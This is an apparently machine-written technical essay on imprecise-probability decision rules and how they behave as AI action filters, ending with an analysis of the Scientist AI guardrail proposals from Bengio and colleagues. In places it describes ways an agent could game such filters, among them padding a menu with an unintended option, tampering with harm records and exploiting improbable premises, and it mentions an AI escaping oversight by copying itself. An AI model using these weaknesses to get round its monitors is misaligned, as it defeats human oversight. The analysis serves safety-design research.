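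However, maximality can let an agent pay for evidence of doubtful relevance. In the earlier example, a bet on a fair coin was worth 0.5, the alternative was worth 0.4, and the agent could learn whether the coin's result matched an event of unknown probability *q*. One plan is to buy the answer, then bet after a match and take 0.4 after a mismatch. Before the fee, this plan is worth 0.2 + 0.5*q*, which rises to 0.7 if *q* is 1. Maximality rejects it in favour of the plain bet only if the fee exceeds 0.2.

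The scanner example shows how deciding case by case can go wrong. Whichever colour the scanner shows, the probability of loss may lie on either side of the break-even rate, so maximality leaves the deletion undecided. But before the scan, under every distribution, permitting all deletions is worth 0.2 more than vetoing them all, so maximality rejects the plan of vetoing everything. A filter that scans first, applies maximality to each folder and vetoes whatever is undecided will therefore veto everything, which is the plan maximality rejected before the scan.

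## E-admissibility: keeping what is best under at least one distribution

Maximality keeps waiting in the repair example, even though no value of *p* makes waiting the best option. E-admissibility, Isaac Levi's rule, removes such options. It keeps an option X only if at least one distribution P in the credal set meets this condition:

expected value of X under P ≥ expected value of Y under P, for every option Y on the menu

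Maximality is more lenient than E-admissibility because it lets an option match or beat each rival under a different distribution. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference with a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if one expert thinks it at least as good as every other option. It is maximal if, for each rival, some expert thinks it at least as good as that rival, even if the expert differs from rival to rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may not be E-admissible. Levi's full theory applies a second test to the E-admissible options, which belongs with the discussion of undecided actions.

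### The repair example

Repairing A is best when *p* is at least 0.5, and repairing B is best when *p* is at most 0.5, so E-admissibility keeps both. It rejects the costlier route, as maximality does. Waiting is at least as good as repairing A only if *p* is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as repairing B only if *p* is 0.6 or more. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so E-admissibility also rejects waiting, which Gamma-maximin selects.

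| Rule | Options it keeps |
|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Wait |
| E-admissibility | Repair A, repair B |
| Maximality | Repair A, repair B, wait |
| Interval dominance | All four |

E-admissibility would still rule out waiting if the evidence were weaker. Even if *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, at every value one of the repairs would be worth at least 0.5.

A filter that applies the rule to a full menu permits either repair, because the rule rejects the null action, although each repair's probability of harm could be as high as 0.75. An agent that wants to repair A can therefore get permission by adding the repair of B to the menu, with no intention of carrying it out. This does not work if the filter compares each proposal only with waiting. Such a filter leaves both repairs undecided, as it would under maximality or interval dominance.

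### An option that survives every single comparison

Waiting is E-admissible when the only alternative is repairing A and when the only alternative is repairing B, but not when both repairs are available. This violates the condition economists call expansion, which requires that an option acceptable on each of two menus also be acceptable on the combined menu.

The other three rules satisfy expansion. Maximality and interval dominance reject an option only when a single alternative beats it, and that alternative must already have been on one of the two menus. Under Gamma-maximin, an option with the highest lower expectation on both menus also has the highest on the combined menu.

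A filter that uses E-admissibility therefore can't reach its verdict by comparing options two at a time. Its verdicts are also harder to explain. If an operator asks which repair is better than waiting, there is no answer, because either repair may be worse than waiting.

### The case for rejecting waiting

The usual defence of the rule is that an agent who can toss a coin can do better than waiting. Repairing A on heads and B on tails is worth 0.5 at every value of *p*, compared with 0.4 for waiting (see the section on Gamma-maximin). The coin need not be fair, since any chance of repairing A between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a mixture that beats waiting across the whole range of *p*. If such a mixture is available, maximality also rejects waiting.

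Peter Walley proved a general version of this result. If the menu includes every mixture of its options and the credal set is closed, E-admissibility and maximality keep the same options. Schervish and colleagues prove it again by showing that, when E-admissibility rejects an option because it is not best under any distribution in a closed set, some mixture of the E-admissible options is better under every distribution in that set.

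Under E-admissibility, mixing two rejected options never produces an acceptable one, because the mixture's expected value under any distribution lies between the values of its parts. Gamma-maximin lacks this property, as it rejects both repairs but accepts the coin flip between them.

### Does the defence hold for one irreversible action?

Suppose the agent can attempt only one repair, and repairing the wrong part destroys the machine. The coin argument doesn't depend on repetition, because a single fair toss has a one-half chance of selecting the faulty part, wherever the fault is. If the values of 0 and 1 already account for the destruction, the toss is better than waiting under every distribution.

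However, this supports tossing the coin, not choosing a repair directly. E-admissibility permits repairing A even though that may be worth only 0.25. The coin is reliable because its result is independent of the fault, whereas an agent's choice may not be. A deceptive agent that knew where the fault was could choose the wrong part every time. The filter would therefore have to toss the coin itself and stick to the result. If it compared the selected repair with waiting after the toss, the verdict would again be undecided.

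Irreversibility may also make waiting more valuable than the example assumes. If a diagnosis might arrive tomorrow, waiting preserves the chance to use it. Waiting is E-admissible if it is worth at least 0.5, and it is the only E-admissible option if it is worth more than 0.75.

An action filter with a low caution threshold would also veto the coin toss whatever its expected value, because the toss has a harm probability of 0.5 under every distribution. Many risky actions also have no counterpart that does well exactly when they do badly. In the log-file example, no available action becomes safe just when deleting the files becomes dangerous. Mixing the deletion with doing nothing reduces the risk and the benefit in the same proportion, so the mixture can't beat both options. The defence works for a single irreversible action only when the available actions offset each other's risks, the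 filter controls the randomisation, and the designers accept expected value as the standard.

### Credal sets that only this rule distinguishes

Walley's theorem requires a closed credal set. Schervish and colleagues show what can happen when the set is not closed, using three states with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
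| Sure payment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *p*₁ |
| Mixed bet | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ |

In their credal set, *p*₁ is at most 1/3 and *p*₂ is at most 2*p*₁, but *p*₂ is strictly below 2*p*₁ whenever *p*₁ is 0.2 or less. The mixed bet is never best, because the sure payment is worth more when *p*₁ is 0.2 or less, and the bet on state 1 is worth more when *p*₁ is above 0.2.

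Adding the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes the mixed bet E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. Maximality keeps the mixed bet with or without this distribution. More generally, maximality and Gamma-maximin each give the same result for both sets on any menu, because they depend only on comparisons between pairs of options.

The result shows that E-admissibility does not reduce to pairwise comparisons, even when the agent can mix its options, but it gives a filter's designer little reason to prefer the rule. If the mixed bet's payoff in state 2 changes at all, the verdict is the same for both sets. And no finite amount of evidence could establish whether a credal set includes a particular boundary point.

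### Near misses and narrow support

E-admissibility does not distinguish an option that narrowly fails from one that fails badly. Jansen and colleagues propose a rule with an adjustable tolerance, ε. An option passes if, for each rival, we can choose a distribution in the credal set under which the option is at least as good as that rival, with no two of the chosen distributions more than ε apart. The rule is equivalent to E-admissibility when ε is zero and to maximality when ε equals the greatest distance between distributions in the credal set. A single linear program can check whether an option passes.

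The distance between two distributions here is the sum of the absolute differences in their state probabilities. In the repair example, waiting is as good as repairing A at *p* = 0.4 and as good as repairing B at *p* = 0.6. The probability of each fault differs by 0.2 between those two distributions, so the distance is 0.4, and waiting passes once ε reaches that value.

Jansen and colleagues give an example with the same two repairs and the same sure 0.4, but *p* ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 and a fourth option is worth 0.6 in one state and 11/35, or about 0.31, in the other. Gamma-maximin ranks the sure payment and the fourth option equally, and E-admissibility rejects both. The fourth option passes at ε = 0.2 and the sure payment only at 0.6, so they suggest that the fourth option may be preferable. However, the score depends on which options are available, and without the fourth option the sure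 payment would pass at 0.4. An agent could therefore make a null action look less acceptable by adding an alternative that resembles it.

Jansen and colleagues also measure how much of the credal set supports an E-admissible option. The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions under which the option is best. Here they measure distance by the largest difference in the probability of any one state. In their example, the first repair is best for *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, an extent of 0.3, and the second is best from 0.3 to 0.5, an extent of 0.2.

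This measure can exaggerate the support for an option whose favourable distributions form a long, thin region. The uniform extent guards against this by using half the width of the largest standard shape that fits inside the region, which gives 0.15 and 0.1. In the repair example, both repairs have a maximal extent of 0.25 and a uniform extent of 0.125.

A designer could require that an action be best across a region of some minimum size in the credal set, so that one eccentric theory could not keep a dangerous action on the list. But a region's size does not measure its credibility, since a large region may contain only far-fetched theories and the theory that best predicted the data may lie in a small one. Treating size as a guide to likelihood amounts to adopting a uniform prior over the credal set, and the reason for using a set was that nobody could justify a prior.

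### Elga's two bets

E-admissibility is exposed to the same money pump as maximality, and it can also make an agent refuse a certain gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The agent receives the offers one after the other, knows in advance that both are coming, and learns nothing about H in between. It cares only about money, and its probability for H, *h*, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

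| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the bet against H | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25*h* | −5 to 12.5 |
| Take only the bet on H | 15 | −10 | 25*h* − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise probability always takes at least one bet, because the bet against H is favourable when *h* is below 0.6 and the bet on H is favourable when *h* is above 0.4. Under E-admissibility, the agent may refuse the bet against H because *h* could be 0.8, and then refuse the bet on H because *h* could be 0.1. It then gains nothing, although taking both bets would have guaranteed a gain of 5. A filter that judges each request separately and vetoes any that the rule leaves undecided is certain to refuse both bets.

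Elga considers several ways to avoid the loss and concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities. The agent could act on the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but it would then bet as if the evidence supported exactly that figure. After refusing the bet against H, it could narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 and so take the other bet, but refusing a bet provides no evidence about the weather. Or it could follow a plan, or a rule against bad sequences, that requires it to take the second bet after refusing the first. Elga objects that the second bet has the same payoffs for an agent who refused the first as for one who was never offered it, so rationality cannot require them to choose differently.

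Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both. In a passage that Elga quotes, he denies that an agent must optimise under the same distribution in two separate decisions. An agent who refuses both still forgoes the 5, even if Levi's view of rationality is tenable.

Elga's objection to plans has less force against a filter, whose designers care about the total result of its verdicts and can make it keep a record. If the menu contains the four whole plans, E-admissibility and the other three rules all reject refusing both, which is worth 5 less than taking both under every distribution. Huntley and Troffaes showed that working backwards through the decisions gives the same result under E-admissibility if the agent carries forward whole plans. The loss therefore comes from judging the requests one at a time.

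A filter without advance notice could hold the first request until the second arrives and assess them together. It would have to ensure that the agent carries out both, since taking only the bet against H could be worth −5. A filter with a fixed harm threshold would also veto the pair, despite its certain profit, if a loss of 10 counts as harm. One of the two bets always loses 10, so the pair's probability of harm would be 1.

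### The replies and what they cost

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent never chooses directly between taking both bets and refusing both. The rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state therefore does not settle the matter. Chandler considers a weaker version of Elga's principle, which applies only if the agent knows its current beliefs, remembers its earlier choice, and is certain that it will later choose rationally with the same beliefs about H.

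Gamma-maximin satisfies the weaker principle. If an agent has taken the first bet, against H, it will also take the second, because a sure 5 is better than a worst case of −5. If it has refused the first bet, it will also refuse the second, which on its own has a worst case of −7.5. An agent that foresees this treats the first decision as a choice between 5 and 0, so it takes the first bet. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that Gamma-maximin escapes the original argument.

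Even with foresight, an agent that follows E-admissibility can violate the weaker principle. Chandler proves this for E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains that a permissive rule allows either response to the second bet, so the agent cannot use the rule to predict what it will do. Chandler therefore defends imprecise probabilities by giving up E-admissibility for a rule under which, as Elga notes, an agent may pay to avoid information. The defence also depends on advance notice of the second bet. A Gamma-maximin filter that sees only the current request vetoes both bets, because their worst cases are −5 and −7.5 respectively.

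Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Mahtani includes them among the critics who rely on foresight, and objects that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably. A filter that runs fixed code is easier to predict than a person, so this objection is weaker for the filter, provided its credal set stays the same between requests. A drawback of Bradley and Steele's position is that free evidence can be unwelcome, as they found in *Can free evidence be bad?*.

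*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) summarises a different approach, due to Sarah Moss. The agent identifies with one distribution from its set and maximises expected value under it. It can later switch to another, but seldom does. While it keeps to one distribution, it takes at least one of the two bets. It can refuse both only by switching between the two offers, for example from *h* = 0.7 to *h* = 0.3. If a filter used this rule, someone would have to choose its distribution, which is the kind of arbitrary choice that a credal set was meant to avoid. Until the next switch, the filter would behave as if it had a single precise forecast.

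Susanna Rinard's reply, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats imprecise probability as a form of vagueness. An action is determinately permissible if every distribution in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some do, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing either bet falls into this last class, but refusing both is determinately impermissible because no single distribution permits it. The drawback for a filter is that it still has to do something with each request. Under Rinard's theory, vetoing both is impermissible, but neither veto is identified as the mistake.

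Bradley raises a further problem for both Moss's and Rinard's theories, using a version of Ellsberg's urn with two draws and the marble replaced between them. The agent shows the usual preference for known odds, choosing red over blue on the first draw and "not red" over "not blue" on the second. The first choice requires a probability of blue below 1/3 and the second requires one above 1/3, so neither theory can justify both preferences. A probability of exactly 1/3 would make the agent indifferent and so allow both choices, but Bradley argues that a slightly larger prize on blue would then reverse the first, whereas a real preference for known odds would survive such a small change.

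Moss and Rinard avoid the problem with Elga's bets by requiring that one distribution support the whole sequence, but this requirement also prevents their theories from accommodating Ellsberg's preferences. They could reply that a theory of rational choice need not accommodate them. Bradley answers that those preferences are often part of the case for imprecise probabilities. A filter's designer who uses a credal set for another reason, such as being unable to justify a prior, can give up the Ellsberg choices more easily. But a designer who wants the filter to favour known failure rates over unknown ones on every request cannot use either theory.

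## The rule in the Scientist AI guardrail

Scientist AI, proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide it into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They propose using it, among other things, to filter the actions of other AI systems.

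The agenda's papers give this filter different decision rules. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues compared averaging with two rules that rely on pessimistic but plausible theories. The 2025 paper combined a threshold with a stricter test. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues used a single probability and compared the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

### Finding one cautious theory

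The 2024 paper begins with an easy case, in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of theories is finite or countable, the theories are distinct, and the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches one as data accumulate.

The filter for this case looks for a single theory that is both plausible and cautious. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and selects the theory with the largest product:

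cautious theory = the theory with the highest P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data)

The filter vetoes the action if the probability of harm under the selected theory exceeds C. The posterior predictive rule adds up the same products, but the filter uses them only to select the theory.

Proposition 3.3 in the paper states that, after enough data, the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as under the true one. Let *w*₁ and *h*₁ be the posterior probability and the harm probability for the cautious theory, and *w*₀ and *h*₀ those for the true theory. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of these two probabilities, so *w*₁*h*₁ ≥ *w*₀*h*₀. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so *w*₀*h*₁ ≥ *w*₁*h*₁. Therefore *w*₀*h*₁ ≥ *w*₀*h*₀, and *h*₁ ≥ *h*₀.

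The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, and the filter can fail when there is too little. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.1 and a false theory has the remaining 0.9. The probability of harm is 0.05 under the true theory and 0.008 under the false one. The products are 0.005 and 0.0072, so the filter selects the false theory and, with C = 0.01, permits the action. A filter that averaged over the two theories would have vetoed it, because the posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.0122.

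### Keeping a set of plausible theories

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because what it sees depends on what it has already done. For this harder case, Bengio and colleagues use a set of theories. The filter ranks the theories from most to least probable and adds up their posterior probabilities as it goes down the list. It keeps a theory if that theory accounts for at least a fraction α of the running total:

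keep theory *n* if P(theory *n* | data) ≥ α × (total for theories 1 to *n*)

The filter vetoes an action if any theory in this plausible set puts the probability of harm above C. The plausibility cut-off α is between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 1 keeps only the most probable theory, and lower values keep more. The posterior probabilities shrink and the running total grows further down the list, so the filter can stop at the first theory that fails the plausibility test.

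Suppose there are four theories, C is 0.01, and an agent proposes two actions, X and Y.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Harm from X | Harm from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.001 |

The plausible set contains theories 1 and 2 when the cut-off is 0.1, and also theory 3 when it is 0.05. The next table lists the probability of harm that each filter compares with C.

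| Filter | Action X | Verdict on X | Action Y | Verdict on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.036 | Veto | 0.0067 | Permit |
| One cautious theory | 0.9 | Veto | 0.02 | Veto |
| Plausible set, cut-off 0.1 | 0.004 | Permit | 0.02 | Veto |
| Plausible set, cut-off 0.05 | 0.2 | Veto | 0.02 | Veto |

Neither the plausible-set filter nor averaging is always more cautious. With a cut-off of 0.1, the plausible-set filter is more lenient on X and stricter on Y. Nearly all of the average for X comes from theories 3 and 4, which the cut-off removes. For Y, only theory 2's forecast exceeds the limit, but averaging combines it with three lower ones.

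The plausible-set filter can be too lenient because it discards some theories. If the discarded theories have a total posterior probability of *d*, an action that passes can have a posterior predictive probability of harm as high as (1 − *d*)C + *d*. In the example, *d* is 0.1 and this limit is 0.109, more than ten times C. A designer who wants protection from both kinds of mistake could run both filters and veto an action that fails either.

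The filter closely matches Gamma-maximin, although the paper describes its theories as "cautious but plausible" and does not present the filter as a version of that rule. If the credal set consists of all mixtures of the theories that pass the cut-off, the filter's number is the upper probability of harm. If the null action also has a fixed value and C is set to the break-even probability, the filter applies Gamma-maximin.

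The filter starts from one precise prior, calculates one posterior and then discards the improbable theories, so a different prior can produce a different set. In most of the literature on imprecise probability, by contrast, a credal set reflects the lack of any good reason to prefer one prior.

Using the posterior protects against some problems of worst-case rules. In Grünwald and Halpern's example with an ambiguous test, the theory that predicted the result badly has a posterior probability of 0.1. A cut-off of 0.2 would remove that theory, but a cut-off of 0.05 would keep it.

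### How low the cut-off has to be

Proposition 4.5 applies when α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest forecast in the plausible set never falls below the true probability of harm in any context.

If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior probability never rises on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from by holding. Such a stock has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting price, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price. Likewise, the true theory's posterior probability has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. If it never falls that far and α is less than a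 twentieth of the prior, the true theory stays in the plausible set, so the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence, the cut-off has to be below 0.0005. When the leading theory has a posterior probability of 0.6, a cut-off of 0.1 allows at most five theories in the set, while one of 0.0005 allows about a thousand. The larger set is much more likely to contain a theory that blocks a harmless action.

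The problem is worse with the kind of prior that Bengio and colleagues favour in the 2025 paper, which falls exponentially with the length of a theory. Ten extra bits of description reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024, so a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. No designer could know that prior in advance, and a cut-off low enough to satisfy the condition would exclude very little.

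In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that does not require a plausible set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For action X, with the same prior of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.018 ÷ 0.0005 = 36. Since no probability can exceed 1, this does not constrain X's harm probability. The plausible set gives a much tighter bound, but they note that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

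All these results require the true theory to be on the list. The paper's appendix gives an example where it isn't, with a fair coin and two theories that treat it as biased in opposite directions. The posterior never settles, and each theory's posterior probability comes close to 1 infinitely often. Suppose the theories put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.1, and tails is the harmful outcome. Starting from even priors, once there have been two more heads than tails, the second theory has a posterior probability of about 0.012. A cut-off of 0.05 removes it, so the filter's upper probability of harm is 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. Averaging over the posterior is only slightly better, giving a probability of 0.11.

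The plausible set has a clearer advantage when an agent might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose two theories agree about everything except whether harm is what actually happens or what the records show. As long as the recording works, no observation favours either theory, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. A sufficiently low cut-off is then very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the filter can veto the first attempt at it. Averaging might permit that attempt. If the first theory has a weight of 0.005 and is the only one under which tampering is harmful, the posterior predictive probability of harm is at most 0.005, which is below C = 0.01.

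### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about their payoffs from the results. Their bandit has ten arms, each with a string of ten random bits that the agent can see. Another ten-bit string is hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which its string and the hidden string both have a 1. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

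There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, each corresponding to a theory. The agent starts with equal priors and updates them after every reward. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. This is meant to represent a conflict between safety and a user's objective, such as profit. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the filter rejects all ten arms.

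The experiment included 10,000 episodes with each of four filters at several values of C. Three were the posterior predictive filter, the filter with one cautious theory and the plausible-set filter. The fourth used the probability of harm under the true theory, so it shows what a threshold can achieve with perfect forecasts.

| Filter | Deaths | Reward and rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally more reward than the posterior predictive filter at larger C |
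| Posterior predictive | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally less reward than cheating at larger C |
| One cautious theory | Low | Rejects most actions, so reward is low |
| Plausible set, cut-off near 0 | Low, even at larger C | Rejects almost all actions, so reward is low |
| Plausible set, middling cut-off | Sometimes more than the posterior predictive filter, sometimes fewer | Similar to the posterior predictive filter |
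| Plausible set, cut-off near 1 | Frequent | Rarely rejects an action; more reward up to a point |

Even with perfect forecasts, there were many deaths at C = 0.1, because small permitted risks add up over 25 steps. With a cut-off near 1, the agent earned more by taking more risks, but this trend began to reverse at C = 0.1 because explosions ended episodes before the agent could collect the rewards.

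The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to averaging. At a moderate cut-off, neither was consistently better, and at a low one, the plausible-set filter achieved safety by stopping the agent from doing much. The filter with one cautious theory was about as conservative, although the experiment violated that filter's assumptions because the observations were not independent draws from a fixed distribution and some hidden strings implied identical rewards.

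A second test measured how often the highest forecast in the plausible set overestimated the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or explosions. Since every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, Proposition 4.5 guarantees overestimates at least 90 per cent of the time at a cut-off of 0.0001, but gives no guarantee once the cut-off exceeds about 0.001. At larger cut-offs, the actual frequency was far above the guaranteed level. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a high cut-off usually led to underestimates. These errors matter most, and the overall rate hides them because less dangerous actions raise it.

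The bandit is also an easy setting for these filters. The true theory is always on the list, the list of 1,024 theories is short enough to calculate the posterior exactly, and the agent does not look for weaknesses in the filter. Bengio and colleagues list calculating the posterior and handling agents that look for weaknesses among their open problems for real systems. They suggest that a mentor could limit overcaution by demonstrating harmless behaviour to the agent.

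### Any reasonable reading of the safety goal

The 2025 paper sets out the agenda without equations and describes the filter in more than one way. In the simplest version, the system withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In a fuller description, the filter also blocks an action if harm is "plausible under any reasonable interpretation of safety goals". The paper then gives a procedure in which the filter collects the plausible interpretations of the safety goal, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

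These tests can disagree. Suppose the goal for the log-file agent is "do not lose customer data", and the goal has three possible readings.

| Reading | Weight | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent loss of data | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| No loss of access for a day or more | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| No deletion of any copy, even with a backup | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is about 0.016, so a filter with C = 0.05 permits the deletion. The probability of violating at least one reading is 0.3 or higher, so the three-step procedure rejects the deletion.

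The three-step procedure can be stricter than even a worst-case rule, which uses the highest probability of violation under any reading. Suppose there are ten readings, and an action violates each with probability 0.01 but never two at once. The average and highest probabilities are both 0.01, but the probability of violating at least one reading is 0.1. With C = 0.05, only the three-step procedure rejects the action.

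The paper also gives no probability cutoff for "plausible" in the description with two grounds for blocking. If the cutoff is at or below C, the ordinary threshold is redundant, because an average over the reasonable readings can exceed C only if at least one of them does. The paper also does not specify how odd a reading must be before the filter can ignore it. Without such a limit, one far-fetched reading could block almost any action.

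Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend averaging over explanations. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, they want the system to calculate the overall probability of harm, not choose one explanation arbitrarily. Their inference machine therefore uses the posterior predictive probability. The three-step procedure can be read as combining the two approaches, with the filter averaging over theories of the world but not over readings of the goal. Their short-term plan instead calls for a filter that estimates "probabilistic bounds over worst-case scenarios".

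The paper mentions imprecise probability only in passing. It leaves open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough about the choice of theories, cites the textbook *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* among other works, and then uses ordinary posteriors.

It also includes a veto that does not depend on how high the forecast is. A conditional probability is a ratio, so it is undefined if the condition is impossible and unreliable if the condition is very improbable. If a query's premise has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in ten million in the joint probability of the premise and harm shifts the harm forecast by 0.1. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the filter to reject queries with impossible premises, and also those with very improbable ones, especially when harm could result. Otherwise, a capable AI system could use contradictory instructions to find a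 loophole.

### Measuring harm against abstention

The 2026 paper has a precise rule. The component that makes the forecasts is the Predictor, a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The filter compares its forecasts of harm with and without the answer in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

rise = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

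The filter withholds the answer if the rise is at least α. This α is a trigger measured in log-odds and is unrelated to the plausibility cut-off in the 2024 paper, which determines which theories that paper's filter uses. With a trigger of 0.1, the filter withholds any answer that would raise the odds of harm by about 10.5 per cent or more. The two numbers are easy to confuse because lowering either one makes its filter stricter.

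If the designer sets the trigger at ln 2 (about 0.69), the filter withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. The extra risk this allows depends on the baseline, the probability of harm if the system abstains.

| Baseline probability of harm | Probability after doubling the odds | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 |
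| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.047 |

The rule in effect sets a caution threshold that changes with the baseline. At a baseline of one in a million, the filter allows just under one extra chance in a million. At a baseline of 0.1, it allows an increase of about 0.08, some 80,000 times as much.

Expected utility does not support this pattern, because for a given benefit and loss, the largest increase in risk worth accepting is the same at every baseline. The log-odds rule withholds an answer that would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, but releases one that would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.17, an increase nearly 8,000 times as large.

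A relative scale makes more sense for harms that would hardly ever occur without the system. One example from Bengio and colleagues is a system that escapes human oversight by copying itself to an outside server. The baseline should be tiny, which makes the rule very strict. The rule is more troubling for a chatbot that talks to people in a mental-health crisis. If the harm event is serious harm to the particular user, the people at greatest risk would get the loosest limit. A designer could correct this by also limiting the absolute increase in risk.

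Low baselines also make increases in the probability of harm hard to detect in practice. To detect a doubling from one in a million, the Predictor has to distinguish probabilities that differ by one in a million. The paper clips extreme probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds, so it treats any value below a small floor as equal to the floor. If the floor were 0.0001, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.000001 to 0.00005 would register as no change.

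### One posterior instead of a set

The log-odds filter uses only the Predictor's single posterior, so it is a posterior predictive rule rather than a form of Gamma-maximin. It never leaves an answer undecided. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to provide caution by itself, because a dangerous interpretation of the evidence raises the forecast probability of harm in proportion to its weight.

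Whether that is enough for a veto depends on the baseline. Action X in the earlier example had a posterior predictive probability of harm of 0.036. If the baseline is 0.001, X raises the odds about 37-fold, and a filter with a trigger of ln 2 vetoes it. If the baseline is 0.03, X raises the odds by about 20 per cent, and the filter permits it.

Averaging before comparing can also hide a danger. Suppose two theories are equally probable. Under the first, the probability of harm is 0.1 whether or not the system answers. Under the second, it is one in a million if the system abstains and 0.01 if it answers, so answering raises the odds of harm about ten-thousandfold. The average probability is about 0.05 if the system abstains and 0.055 if it answers, so the odds rise by about 11 per cent. The filter releases the answer because the high background risk under the first theory masks the effect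 under the second. A filter that applied the same trigger to each theory separately would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues recommend setting the trigger conservatively to allow for the difference between the Predictor's estimate and the exact posterior. If a designer will accept any increase short of a doubling, and the estimated rise may be wrong by up to 0.3, the trigger should be about 0.39 instead of 0.69. This worst-case adjustment covers only errors of calculation. More computing power should shrink those errors, but theories that fit the data equally well would still disagree, and the filter would still average over their disagreement.

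The two papers' guarantees differ for the same reason. Proposition 4.5 in the 2024 paper concerns the probability of harm under the true theory. The 2026 paper uses the exact posterior as its standard of safety and leaves open whether the data are sufficient for that posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. If the posterior gives a weight of only 0.02 to a true theory that predicts disaster, a Predictor that reproduces the posterior perfectly will also underestimate the probability of disaster.

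### From single answers to a whole deployment

The trigger limits each answer separately, so answers that pass can still be dangerous together. Suppose every answer falls just short of doubling the odds of harm, and the effects multiply. If the probability of harm starts at one in a million, 17 such answers would raise it to nearly 0.12. Each released answer also raises the baseline for the next, which increases the probability the next answer is allowed to add. The eighteenth could add more than 0.09.

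The 2026 paper therefore defines a separate limit for the whole deployment. The limit applies to the difference between the log-odds of harm when the system answers queries behind the filter and the log-odds when it abstains on every query. If the difference exceeds the limit, the paper classes the Predictor as dangerous. The filter doesn't enforce this limit while it runs. Bengio and colleagues say that a low trigger doesn't guarantee compliance with the limit, and that designers must check or assume compliance for each harm and deployment.

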